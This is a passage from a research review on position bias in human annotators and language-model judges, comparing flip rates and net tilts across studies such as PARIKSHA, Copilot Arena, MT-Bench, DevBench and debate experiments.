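Combining several annotators' verdicts can also enlarge a bias they share. If three annotators each independently chose the second of two equally good answers 53% of the time, their majority would choose it 54.5% of the time. A typical annotator's bias may therefore be smaller than the bias in the published labels.

### Two tests that swapped the answers

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 language models in ten Indian languages. Workers for Karya, an Indian data company, read a question and two answers on a smartphone, chose the better answer or a tie, and explained their choice aloud. Three people judged each pair, and the result was the majority verdict, or a tie if all three disagreed. The researchers repeated 10% of the pairs with the order of the answers swapped. Going by the reported totals, that was nearly 2,000 pairs, from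 about 130 in Marathi to 380 in Hindi.

The human verdict stayed the same on over 90% of these swapped pairs, averaged across languages. GPT-4 judged the same comparisons and was also over 90% consistent. Each model's answers appeared equally often in both slots, so a slot preference would have shown up in the overall totals. Watts and colleagues saw no particular lean toward either option. If fewer than 10% of the verdicts changed after a swap, any net preference for one slot must be under 10 percentage points.

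This is the best evidence that order can matter little to human raters, but the test's design favors high consistency. A majority vote of three people is steadier than one person's judgment, and these raters often disagreed, with an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.54 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A tie in both orders also counts as consistent.

Many of the pairs were probably also easy to judge. The 30 models ranged from GPT-4o to small models with little training in Indian languages, and some answers were gibberish. GPT-4's consistency also suggests that the pairs were easy, since it had been much less consistent in 2023 when it compared answers from ChatGPT and Vicuna, which were closely matched. Every repeated pair was also swapped, so we can't tell how many of the changes were noise.

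Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, scored both people and models by the share of pairs on which a judge chose the same position, first or second, in both orders. They hired 75 experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and divided them into groups of three. Each group judged 30 pairs of answers to one question, for 750 pairs in all, and had to pick a winner. The researchers calculated the score separately for each position but, when comparing people with the model Vicuna-13B, reported only the larger number, which was 20% for people and 32% for Vicuna.

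Koo and colleagues concluded that people were less biased than the models on average. The two numbers are hard to interpret, though, because someone choosing at random would pick each slot twice on about 25% of pairs. If people chose their favored slot twice on 20% of pairs, they chose the other slot twice on 0% to 20%, so their flip rate was between 20% and 40% and their net tilt was between 0 and 20 points. Vicuna chose the first slot twice on 32% of pairs and the second twice on 17%, which gives a flip rate of 49% but a net tilt of only 15 points. So Vicuna flipped more often than people, but people may have had the larger tilt.

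Noise probably explains part of the human flip rate. The workers' rankings of the models overlapped by only 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, and people who disagree with each other that much are unlikely to be very consistent in their own judgments.

### Programmers who take the first suggestion

The largest human order effect comes from programmers choosing between code completions while doing their own work. For *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built an extension for a popular code editor that shows a programmer two suggested completions, one above the other. The programmer presses Tab to accept the top one, presses Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, or ignores both and keeps typing. Accepting a completion counts as a vote for the model that wrote it. Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes.

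Users chose the top completion 86% of the time, a net tilt of 72 points. The software put the two completions in random order, so differences in quality can't explain the tilt. The flip rate can't be smaller than the net tilt, so if the same users had voted on each pair in both orders, at least 72% of pairs would have flipped.

Chi and colleagues asked whether users were simply pressing the easier key. Users took a median of 6 seconds to accept the top completion and 9 seconds to accept the bottom one. The researchers took the 6 seconds as a sign that the choice was not automatic. But 6 seconds is also enough time to read one short completion, find it acceptable and take it, which would be close to the satisficing found in surveys. Another of their results supports this explanation. Users who chose the bottom completion took longer when the two were more alike, as one would expect if they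 were comparing them, but users who chose the top one did not.

Even when the order of the completions is randomized, an order effect this large makes the votes much less informative. Suppose that in every pair, one language model's completion would have a 73% chance of winning if position didn't matter (d = 1 in the statistical model with an order term). An order term b of about 2.2 would then produce the 86% share. With that order term, the better completion wins only about 60% of the votes, so a leaderboard needs several times as many votes to tell the two language models apart.

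In the same example, votes for the bottom completion are far more informative, because about 85% of them go to the better completion, compared with 56% of votes for the top one. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested model judges against Copilot Arena's votes, but used only votes for the bottom completion because people who accepted the top one might never have looked at the other.

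A small check suggests that the remaining votes reflect quality. A majority of human annotators agreed with the original user on 83% of 30 sample pairs. Agreement was 70% for chat answers about code and 67% for code edits, where the researchers did not apply this filter.

However, the filter discards about six votes in seven, and the pairs it keeps may not be typical, because in each one the second completion was good enough to overcome a strong bias toward the first. The second completion is also the correct answer in every remaining pair, so a judge that always chose the second slot would score 100%. Mittal and colleagues guard against this by running every judge in both orders.

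### Speaking order in AI debates

AI safety via debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems in which two systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. The hope is that a true answer is easier to defend than a false one. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested how well people judge such debates. They had language models argue over who was guilty in four detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The sides took turns presenting the facts, making their arguments and replying, for six turns in all.

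For each story, the researchers wrote one plain debate and 16 more in which one side used a persuasive trick, such as jargon, extra length or faulty logic. Each of 369 people, recruited online, read one of the 68 debates without seeing the original story. They had to read the turns in order and then chose the side they thought was accusing the real culprit. A correct choice earned a 50-cent bonus.

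People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first (179 people) and 41% of the time when it spoke second (190 people). Across both orders, 224 of the 369 people (61%) chose the first speaker, 21 points more than chose the second. Half of those 224 were wrong, and overall accuracy was only 51%.

In the four plain debates, people were right 75% of the time when the true side spoke first and 32% when it spoke second, so 71% chose the first speaker, compared with 50% in an even split. That figure comes from only 72 people. The persuasive tricks moved 8.6% of choices on average toward the side that used them, so speaking first appeared to matter at least as much as using a trick.

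But the order effect may partly be a difference between the stories. Liu and colleagues argue that they avoided this confounding by having the side accusing the culprit speak first in two stories and second in the other two. The order never changed within a story, however, so the 63% and the 41% come from different stories as well as different orders. The difference was statistically significant (p < .001), but the test treated the 369 people as independent observations, even though they had judged debates about only four stories.

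The researchers report accuracy for each story among the 242 people who explained their choice. They showed the same debates, in the same order, to six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The table below converts both sets of results into the share who chose the first speaker.

| Story | Who the first speaker accused | People choosing the first speaker | Models choosing the first speaker |
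|---|---|---|---|
| The missing quarterback | the culprit | 72% | 51% |
| The missing briefcase | an innocent suspect | 71% | 44% |
| The diamond necklace | the culprit | 66% | 34% |
| The leprechaun's trophy | an innocent suspect | 49% | 29% |

People were most accurate on the quarterback and necklace stories, the two in which the side accusing the culprit spoke first. If order had no effect and the stories only differed in difficulty, there would still be a one-in-six chance that these two were the easiest. The evidence for an order effect is therefore far weaker than one would conclude from the reported p-value.

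People and models rank the four stories in the same order by how often they chose the first speaker, so some first speakers apparently had stronger cases than others. But in every story people chose the first speaker more often than the models did, by 20 to 32 points. Over all 408 verdicts, the models chose the first speaker 40% of the time, 21 points less often than the second. This suggests that people lean toward the first speaker, the models lean toward the second, or both. The comparison is rough, because the researchers kept a debate with a trick in it only if the trick had swayed at least one of these models.

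Showing each debate in both orders would separate the effect of order from the effect of the story. This should have been feasible, because the models wrote each turn from a fixed plan without seeing the opponent's actual words. Even then, the result might not carry over to two ordinary answers, because debaters alternate and reply to each other, and the second speaker has the last word.

### People and models in one unit

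Wang, Bukharin and colleagues called their 5.1-point tilt small compared with the 25% to 75% position bias that Zheng and colleagues had found in GPT-4 and Claude. But these are different quantities, because the 5.1 points are a net tilt, while the model figures are the share of swap pairs on which the judge picked the same slot in both orders.

In the 2023 tests by Wang, Li and colleagues, ChatGPT's net tilt was 80 points toward the second slot. By the same arithmetic, GPT-4's was 27.5 points toward the first, if no scores were tied. The annotators' tilt was less than a fifth of GPT-4's, so the conclusion holds for those two models, although the people and the models judged different answers.

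Where people and models judged the same kind of material, the gap is much less clear.

| Study | Net tilt, people | Net tilt, models |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, paid annotators | 5 toward second, perhaps partly answer quality | not measured |
| Watts and colleagues, Indian languages | under 10 | GPT-4: under 10 |
| Koo and colleagues, question answering | between 0 and 20, toward one slot | Vicuna-13B: 15 toward first; GPT-4: 11 toward first |
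| Chi and colleagues, code completions | 72 toward first | not measured |
| Liu and colleagues, debates | 21 toward first, perhaps partly the stories | six models: 21 toward second |

None of the three direct comparisons shows that order affects people less than it affects a good model judge. In Watts and colleagues' test, the order effects for both were under the same limit. In Koo and colleagues' test, the possible range for people includes the figures for both models. In the debates, the effects were equally large but in opposite directions.

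The differences between groups of people are larger than any of these. Annotators whose job was to read and score both answers slightly favored the second, if they favored either, while programmers who could take a suggestion and move on strongly favored the first. The two groups also differed in the length of what they read, the layout and the effort needed to choose each option, so we can't tell from the data which difference mattered. A project that relies on human labels therefore has to measure order effects in its own raters by showing some pairs in both orders.

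## How strong is position bias in model judges, and does it differ between models?

Position bias varied widely between model judges in two 2023 studies. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, so that the two answers were about equally good, and showed every pair to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 reached the same verdict in both orders on 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46%, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, on 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favored whichever answer came first. Lee and colleagues, in *RLAIF*, used three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 as judges. The largest picked the same position, rather than the same answer, in both orders on 18% of pairs, the middle size on 21%, and the smallest on 56%.

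Both results suggest that position bias shrinks as models improve. This still seems true on average, but there are large exceptions. In one test, GPT-5.4, a leading model of early 2026, changed its verdict on two-thirds of the pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. How biased a judge looks, and even which position it favors, depends heavily on what it is comparing.

### Fifteen judges on two benchmarks

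Shi and colleagues collected over 150,000 judgments on two benchmarks from 15 judges, most of them released in 2023 and 2024. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 general questions, the judges compared the answers of 30 models with those of Vicuna-13B and had to pick a winner. On DevBench, a set of software development tasks, they compared the work of ten models with a human's and could declare a tie. Each judge judged every pair in both orders, which makes 2,400 swap pairs on MT-Bench and 1,120 on DevBench.

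The table shows each judge's position consistency and its lean, which is the preference fairness score multiplied by 100. On MT-Bench, where judges could not declare a tie, the lean is the net tilt in percentage points.

| Judge | MT-Bench consistency | MT-Bench lean | DevBench consistency | DevBench lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82% | 2 second | 83% | 13 first |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 82% | 1 second | 76% | 22 second |
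| Llama-3.3-70B | 80% | 5 first | 89% | 3 first |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 77% | 10 second | 79% | 1 second |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 12 first | 80% | 12 first |
| o1-mini | 76% | 4 first | 84% | 7 first |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 75% | 2 second | 79% | 16 second |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 70% | 6 second | 76% | 2 first |
| Claude-3-Opus | 70% | 22 second | 69% | 29 second |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 3 first | 47% | 25 second |
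| Gemini-1.5-flash | 67% | 7 second | mostly failed | – |
| Gemini-1.5-pro | 62% | 23 second | 84% | 3 second |
| Claude-3-Sonnet | 59% | 32 second | 71% | 23 second |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 57% | 18 second | 23% | 75 second |
| Gemini-1.0-pro | 57% | 30 second | 66% | 5 first |

Claude-3-Haiku on DevBench is the extreme case. It changed its verdict on 77% of pairs, nearly always in favor of whatever came second.

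Some of the inconsistency is noise, because Shi and colleagues ran the judges at a setting that makes replies vary. Repetition stability was 0.85 or higher for every judge except Llama-3.1-8B and, on DevBench, Gemini-1.5-flash. For Gemini-1.5-pro it was 0.97 on MT-Bench, which means that two identical calls disagreed about 6% of the time. Its flip rate was 38%, so order caused most of its flips. Stability was 0.90 for o1-mini, the only judge in the set built to reason before answering, which means that two identical calls disagreed about 20% of the time. That is close to its flip rate of 24%, so most of its flips could have happened without a swap.

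### Near-identical stories, summaries and advertisements

Tests from 2026 cover newer judges, and several use pairs that are much harder to tell apart. In April, the benchmark developer Lech Mazur announced a test in which judges compare two lightly edited versions of the same story in both orders (@LechMazur, 2026). According to *Ingest* (2026), an outside summary of the published data, the test began with 193 story pairs and 10,422 answers, which works out to 27 judges. Among pairs with decisive verdicts, the median judge changed its choice when the order was swapped on 45%, and GPT-5.4 did so most often, on 66%.

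Random answers would give a flip rate of 50%, so a median of 45% is not by itself evidence of position bias, but GPT-5.4's 66% is. A judge that ignored the stories and chose its favorite slot 78% of the time would have the same flip rate as GPT-5.4. In a later version with 36 models, the median flip rate was 41.3%, and the first slot received 64.3% of the verdicts. That is about 29 points more than the second slot received, a gap that noise can't explain.

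*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) estimated order terms for three judges that compared pairs of summaries. The judges could declare a tie and ran at a setting that removes most of the randomness. The paper's model measures the slot's effect on a scale half as large as the Bradley–Terry scale, so the table shows twice the paper's estimates. The last column is for two equally good summaries and excludes ties.

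| Judge | Order term b | Second slot both times | First slot both times | Chance of choosing the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −4.7 | 794 pairs | 1 pair | 1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.1 | 273 pairs | 27 pairs | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.2 | 68 pairs | 38 pairs | 45% |

All three judges saw the same summaries, so these figures are directly comparable. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favored the second slot, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was close to neutral, and its estimate is compatible with no bias. The raw counts provide a check on the statistical model. For GPT-4o-mini, the ratio of 27 to 273 gives b = −1.16 by the simple swap-pair formula, almost exactly the published estimate. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the same formula gives about −3.3, but that figure depends on a single pair in the first-slot column.

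In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied advertisements inside chatbot answers. The two versions in each pair contained the same answer and the same ad, but the ad was in a different place. Eight models judged every pair in both orders. They answered six questions about each pair, such as which version read more smoothly, which ad they would be more likely to click and which version they preferred overall, and they could reply "Tie" to any of them. On average, 31.4% of their replies changed with the order. That figure includes cases where a model replied "Tie" in one order but chose a version in the other. It also includes some noise, because each model judged each order only once.

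The table shows the results for overall preference when the ad was labeled "Sponsored". The last column gives the chance of choosing the first of two equally good versions, calculated from the fitted order term and again excluding ties.

| Judge | Replies that changed with the order | Chance of choosing the first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 49% |
| Kimi-K3 | 15% | 45% |
| Grok-4.1 | 18% | 45% |
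| Claude-Opus-4.6 | 24% | 36% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 28% | 30% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 32% | 56% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 33% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40% | 31% |
| Human annotators | not tested | 52% |

Without the label, every judge in the table changed more of its replies, but each leaned the same way as before. The human annotators judged the same pairs in random order and had almost no lean. Five of the eight models, from Claude-Opus-4.6 down, leaned clearly further from an even split than the annotators did. This is better evidence of a gap between people and models than the earlier direct comparisons, but only for the lean. The annotators didn't judge pairs twice, so their flip rate is unknown.

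Open models can lean as far toward the first slot as Claude Haiku 4.5 did toward the second. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), four open models picked a different winner on 55.4% of pairs overall when the answers were swapped, and 77.8% of their verdicts went to the first slot. These figures imply that in nearly all the pairs where the winner changed, the model picked whichever answer came first. Google's Gemma changed its winner most often, on 78.8% of pairs, followed by Yi (53.4%), Llama (47.3%) and Qwen (42.1%).

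A judge that ignores the answers and picks the first slot with probability q will reverse its choice in q² + (1 − q)² of pairs when the order is swapped. To match Gemma's reversal rate of 78.8%, q would have to be 88%. The formula can't explain the rates for Llama and Qwen, which are below its minimum of 50%. Their reversals could come from a weak slot preference, noise or both.

### Are stronger or reasoning models less biased?

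Norman and colleagues provide the broadest evidence, from 21 judges that compared MT-Bench answers in both orders during March and April 2026. The size of the net tilt, which is twice the figure they report, ranged from 0.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 38 points for Qwen 3 8B. The median was about 6 points for the ten judges in their group of frontier and open models, most of them from late 2025 or 2026, and 10 points for the other 11 judges.

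Net tilt is more clearly linked to a judge's ability than to its age. Norman and colleagues also tested the judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 answer pairs in subjects such as mathematics and coding, with labels for which answer is objectively correct. The nine judges that were most accurate on JudgeBench all had a net tilt of about 8 points or less on MT-Bench. Of the other 12, all but GPT-5.4-mini had a tilt of 9 points or more. GPT-5.4-mini tilted by only 3 points, even though it chose the correct answer on just 70% of the JudgeBench pairs.

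| Judge | Accuracy on JudgeBench | Net tilt on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 1 point |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | under 1 point |
| GPT-5.4 | 81% | 17 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 25 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 19 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70% | 3 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | 65% | 38 points |

Better judges tend to favor one position less, but a model's general ability is a poor guide to its bias. GPT-5.4 favored one position about six times as strongly as its smaller version did. Gemini 2.5 Flash was nearly as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it favored one position by 25 points, compared with less than one point for Pro. Larger models aren't always more consistent either. In Shi and colleagues' results, Llama-3.3-70B was more consistent on both benchmarks than Llama-3.1-405B, a slightly older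 model with almost six times as many parameters.

The evidence that reasoning models have less position bias is weaker. Before running the newest judges, Norman and colleagues predicted that three with a "thinking" design, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, would have first-slot shares within 5 percentage points of 50%. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. DeepSeek V3.2 was the third most biased of all 21 judges, and GPT-5.4 was the fourth.

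Reasoning judges do somewhat better on flip rates. Across the four judges that Zarei and colleagues tested on summaries, forced-choice flip rates ran from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b, which reasons before it answers, to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. As with o1-mini, random variation between repeated runs could account for a large part of GPT-OSS-120b's flips. Some reasoning judges therefore seem to have less position bias but more randomness, which is easier to average away. But all these comparisons are between different models, so they can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of size, age and training.

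### Does a model have a stable direction?

Within a single test, a model judge usually favors the same position throughout. Each of the eight judges in LLMAdBench leaned the same way whether or not the ad had a label, although GPT-5.4's lean was too small to distinguish from zero. *PARAPAIRAUDIOBENCH* (Jeon, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) found the same consistency in models that judge recorded speech. The models chose which of two recordings better matched an instruction about speaking style, speed, emphasis, age or gender. Qwen2.5-Omni favored the first recording on all five criteria, and SpeechJudge favored the second on all five. SpeechJudge's accuracy was 29 percentage points higher on average when the correct recording came second.

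The direction of a judge's bias is less consistent across tests. Of the 14 judges with usable results on both of Shi and colleagues' benchmarks, ten favored the same position on both and four switched. Shi and colleagues stress the reversals of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which favored the second answer on MT-Bench and the first on DevBench. But each model was within 2 points of neutral on one of the benchmarks, so these reversals are less dramatic than they sound. Gemini-1.0-pro changed more, from 30 points toward the second answer to 5 toward the first. The benchmarks also differed in their tasks and in whether the judge could declare a tie, so it isn't clear which difference caused the reversals.

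The same model can favor different positions in different tests. GPT-3.5 strongly favored the answer shown first in Zheng and colleagues' test but slightly favored the second in Shi and colleagues', although both used MT-Bench questions. Groups of judges can also differ in which position they favor. The 36 models in Mazur's test clearly favored the first answer overall, whereas six of the eight judges in LLMAdBench measurably favored the second.

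Claude models come closest to sharing a consistent direction of bias within a model family. All four in Shi and colleagues' study favored the second answer on both benchmarks. Claude-Opus-4.6 also favored the second answer when comparing advertisements, as did Claude Haiku 4.5 when comparing summaries. But the pattern doesn't extend to the earlier Claude-v1, which strongly favored the first answer in 2023.

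The quality of the options may partly explain reversals. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) reports that language models comparing résumés and colors favored the first option when all the options were good and later ones when quality was lower. Sensation weighting, with less weight on the first item, predicts the opposite pattern in people. If the finding applies to judges of chatbot answers, a model could favor the first answer on a benchmark with strong answers and the second on a benchmark with weak ones.

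Some apparent reversals in position bias may come from how a study records its verdicts. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini leaned toward the second answer, but Yagubyan reports that it favored the first on 72% of 29 questions (p = 0.024). GPT-4.1-mini favored the first on 59%, which could be chance. Yagubyan shuffled the order between trials but uses "A" both for one particular answer and for whichever answer came first, so these figures may not measure position bias.

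A probably means a particular answer, not the first slot, because GPT-4o-mini's verdict departed from the majority in only 4% of trials on the median question. If A meant the first slot, a judge that preferred one answer regardless of order would choose A in about half the shuffled trials. A 4% rate would then require the judge to choose the first slot almost every time on some questions and the second almost every time on others. The 72% therefore probably reflects a preference for one model's answers. If so, the 4% is evidence against strong position bias on most of the questions, because verdicts that followed the slot would have split about evenly between the two answers.

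### Why rates from different tests can't be ranked

GPT-5.4 took part in three of the 2026 tests, with very different results.

| Test | What the judge compared | Measure | GPT-5.4's result | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| @LechMazur | two edits of one story | flips among decisive pairs | 66% | most flips of 27 judges |
| Norman and colleagues | answers to MT-Bench questions | net tilt | 17 points | fourth most biased of 21 |
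| Ai and colleagues | one answer with a labeled ad in two places | changed replies on overall preference | 13% | fewest changes of eight |

These figures can all be correct, because they measure different things and the pairs differed in difficulty. A judge flips more often when the two answers are nearly equal, so the story test, with its light edits, should produce high flip rates in any judge with even a modest preference for one position. Differences in difficulty probably also explain part of GPT-4's apparent improvement from 65% consistency in Zheng and colleagues' 2023 test to 82% in Shi and colleagues' later one. The first test used two answers from the same model, whereas many pairs in the second compared an answer from Vicuna-13B with one from a much stronger or weaker model.

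The treatment of ties matters too. The story test left out indecisive pairs, LLMAdBench counted a tie in one order as a change of verdict, and Shi and colleagues' version of MT-Bench didn't allow ties. Prompt wording and layout also differed between tests.

The rate can depend on the question, even with the same judge, pairs and prompt. On labeled ads in LLMAdBench, GPT-5.4 changed 13% of its replies about which version read more smoothly when the order was swapped, the lowest rate of the eight judges. It changed 52% of its replies about which ad it would be more likely to click, the highest rate of the eight. Mistral-Large-3 had the lowest rate on the clicking question.

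Claude Haiku 4.5 is an even clearer example. Its net tilt on MT-Bench was only 8 points in Norman and colleagues' test, but on summaries it chose the answer shown second almost every time that order affected its verdict. A developer would have had little reason to expect this from the MT-Bench result alone.

Averages over whole systems can hide order effects. *AgentLens* (2026) describes a swap test on reviews of coding agents, which are programs that carry out software tasks. In a comparison of agents based on Claude Opus and Claude Haiku, chosen for their large difference in quality, all five measures favored the same agent in both orders. *AgentLens* calls order effects secondary in these aggregate checks. The result supports using the reviews to tell a much better agent from a worse one, but it is weak evidence about individual verdicts, because many of them could flip without changing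 which agent came out ahead.

Judges can be ranked fairly when they compare the same pairs using the same prompt and rule for ties, and the ranking applies to that kind of material. The newest judges in these tests, such as Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, date from mid-2026. None of the tests includes the flagship models that the leading companies released that autumn, and GPT-5.4's results give reason not to assume that they are free of position bias.

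## Does position bias shrink when one answer is clearly better?

Swapping the order of two answers flips a model judge's verdict less often when one answer is much better than the other. Fewer flips don't necessarily mean a weaker bias. A judge whose verdicts are partly random will flip most on close pairs even if it favors neither position, and a constant bias changes fewer verdicts when the gap in quality is wide. A wide gap also reduces flips only if the judge can detect it, and some judges flip on most pairs even when one answer is known to be wrong.

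### What a constant bias predicts

In the order-term model, the first answer wins with probability σ(d + b), where d is its quality advantage and b is the advantage of being first. The table shows the flip rate when b is the same for every pair, with the net tilt in parentheses. If b were zero, the better answer would win 88% of the time at d = 2 and 98% at d = 4.

| Order term b | Equal answers (d = 0) | d = 2 | d = 4 |
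|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (0 points) | 21% (0) | 4% (0) |
| 0.5 | 53% (24) | 23% (11) | 4% (2) |
| 1.1 | 63% (50) | 31% (25) | 6% (5) |
| 4.7 | 98% (98) | 94% (94) | 67% (67) |

The last two rows use the sizes that Zhang and colleagues estimated for GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, although both judges favored the second slot.

The first two rows have almost the same flip rates, so a falling flip rate is weak evidence about whether a judge has a moderate bias. The net tilt differs between the two rows, but it also falls as the gap grows, even though b stays the same. The share of flips that go to the first slot stays constant. The ratio of first-slot to second-slot flips is e^(2b) at every gap, so with b = 0.5, 73% of flips go to the first slot. To find out whether the bias itself weakens, a study would have to compare this share on close and distant pairs.

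Some judges run with randomness switched off. If such a judge had a fixed position bias b, swapping the answers would change its verdict exactly when the quality gap was smaller than b, and it would then pick its favored slot in both orders. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, tested four small open models with randomness off. Repeating 100 pairs in the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47, depending on the judge.

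### Gaps inferred from the judge's own verdicts

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare GPT-3.5's answers with those of three other models. LLaMA-13B, the weakest, had no training as a chatbot.

| GPT-3.5 against | Consistent | Favored first slot | Favored second slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 67.5% | 23.8% | 8.8% |
| Vicuna-13B | 73.8% | 23.8% | 2.5% |
| LLaMA-13B | 98.8% | 1.2% | 0% |

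Consistency rose as the opponent got weaker, but the bias toward the first answer did not fall steadily. The bias was 15 points against Claude-v1 and 21 against Vicuna, though with about 80 questions per pair of models, that difference could be due to chance. LLaMA was the only opponent against which the bias almost disappeared.

Shi and colleagues looked for the same relationship in 15 judges. They calculated how often each candidate beat a fixed baseline and used the distance of that win rate from 50% to measure the quality gap. For every judge, consistency formed a U-shaped curve when plotted against the win rate. It was lowest where the candidate and the baseline won about equally often and rose toward either extreme.

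Part of this curve follows from the definition, because the win rates came from the same verdicts as the consistency scores. Let w be the share of pairs that the candidate wins in both orders and l the share that it loses in both. All other pairs count as half a win, so

win rate = w + (1 − w − l)/2 = 1/2 + (w − l)/2.

The quality gap is therefore half the absolute difference between w and l. Consistency is at least w + l, which can't be smaller than that difference, so the gap can't exceed half the consistency. A gap of 0.4 requires a judge that is at least 80% consistent, and the maximum gap of 0.5 requires perfect consistency.

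Suppose a candidate gives the better answer to all ten questions, but the judge changes its verdict on six of them when the order is swapped. The candidate gets four wins and six half-wins, for a win rate of 70%, which is a gap of 0.2 from an even split. With a perfect judge, the gap would be 0.5. A large difference in quality with many flips would be the strongest evidence against the claimed relationship, but it would appear in the data as a small difference in quality.

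The definition partly explains why consistency rises toward the extremes, but not why it is low in the middle. A judge could be fully consistent at a gap of zero by preferring the candidate on half the questions and the baseline on the other half.

The same problem affects the direction of the bias. Under forced choice, the net lean toward one position can't exceed the flip rate, so at a gap of 0.4 it can be at most 20 points. Shi and colleagues found that the GPT judges stayed near neutral at every gap, while Claude-3-Opus and Claude-3-Sonnet leaned less as the gap grew. Because of this limit, any judge with a large lean on close pairs would have to show some such decline.

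A fair test needs a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the judge being tested. The measure has to apply to individual pairs and be fine enough to tell a small difference from none. The study should also report how often the judge picks the first position in both orders, and how often it picks the second in both, with separate figures for pairs that are close in quality and pairs that are far apart.

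### Gaps measured by people

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, met most of these conditions by using texts that people had already rated. The first collection, CLEAR, contains school reading passages. Teachers had compared pairs of passages and picked the one easier for students, and a Bradley–Terry model turned their choices into scores. The second, ASAP 2.0, contains student essays that people had scored from 1 to 6. Brocai and Becker took 200 texts from each collection and had six models compare pairs of them in both orders.

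In the table, "close" pairs are roughly the quarter with the smallest gaps in human ratings, and "far" pairs are roughly the quarter with the largest. For the essays, close pairs had equal scores and far pairs differed by at least two points.

| Judge | CLEAR flips, close | CLEAR flips, far | CLEAR flips toward first | ASAP flips, close | ASAP flips, far | ASAP flips toward first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
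| GPT-5.4-nano | 28% | 10% | 61% | 26% | 15% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34% | 4% | 97% | 38% | 16% | 3% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 30% | 8% | 89% | 35% | 6% | 2% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 27% | 3% | 89% | 23% | 6% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 91% | 54% | 100% | 81% | 47% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 43% | 4% | 99% | 22% | 5% | 86% |

In both collections, every judge reversed its verdict less often after the answers were swapped when they were far apart in quality. The Ministral and Gemma models ran without randomness, so their reversals came from order alone. These results are much better evidence than Shi and colleagues' curve, because the judges had no influence on the quality gaps.

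Brocai and Becker report the direction of the flips only for all pairs together, but for some judges that is enough to work out how the net tilt changed. Gemma-3-4B made nearly all its flips toward the first slot, so its flip rates are also its net tilts. Between close and far pairs, its tilt fell from 91 to 54 points on the reading passages and from 81 to 47 on the essays. GPT-5.4-mini made so few flips toward the second passage that its tilt on close CLEAR pairs must have been at least 28 points, even if all of those flips were on close pairs. On far pairs, its tilt was at most 4 points.

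The observed effect of position bias therefore shrinks as the quality gap grows. The bias itself may not shrink, since a bias of constant strength would produce the same decline. Gemma-3-4B's results also show that a strong bias may outweigh a gap that is obvious to people. These results come from small models judging school texts and may not carry over exactly to larger models judging chatbot answers.

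Flips occur mostly on close pairs, and Brocai and Becker argue that these do little damage to a ranking, because reversing two nearly equal texts hardly changes it. Across the 12 combinations of judge and collection, consistency on far pairs correlated at 0.90 with how well the judge reproduced the human ranking. For close pairs the correlation was only 0.25, which could be chance. Gemma-3-4B flipped on 78% of all CLEAR pairs, compared with 22% for GPT-5.4-nano, yet their rankings matched the teachers' about equally well.

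This argument works best for rankings of texts that vary widely in quality. On a leaderboard of the strongest chatbots, most pairs are close, and Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs will matter more in such cases. The argument does not apply to reward models trained on single verdicts.

### Pairs with a known correct answer

Questions with a correct answer provide another independent measure of how clearly one answer is better. *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering* (Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino, 2025) used 7,609 questions in Italian, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. In the easiest version, the model also saw a passage containing the correct answer. The second version kept both answers but removed the passage. In the third, both answers were wrong and unrelated to the question. The table converts the published accuracy figures into net tilts, counting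 invalid replies toward neither slot.

| Model | With the passage | Without the passage | Two irrelevant answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 first | 27 first | 54 first |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1 first | 3 first | 18 second |
| Gemini 1.5 | 2 first | 16 first | 35 first |
| Gemini 2 | 2 first | 7 second | 26 second |
| Phi-4-14B | 1 first | 12 second | 35 first |

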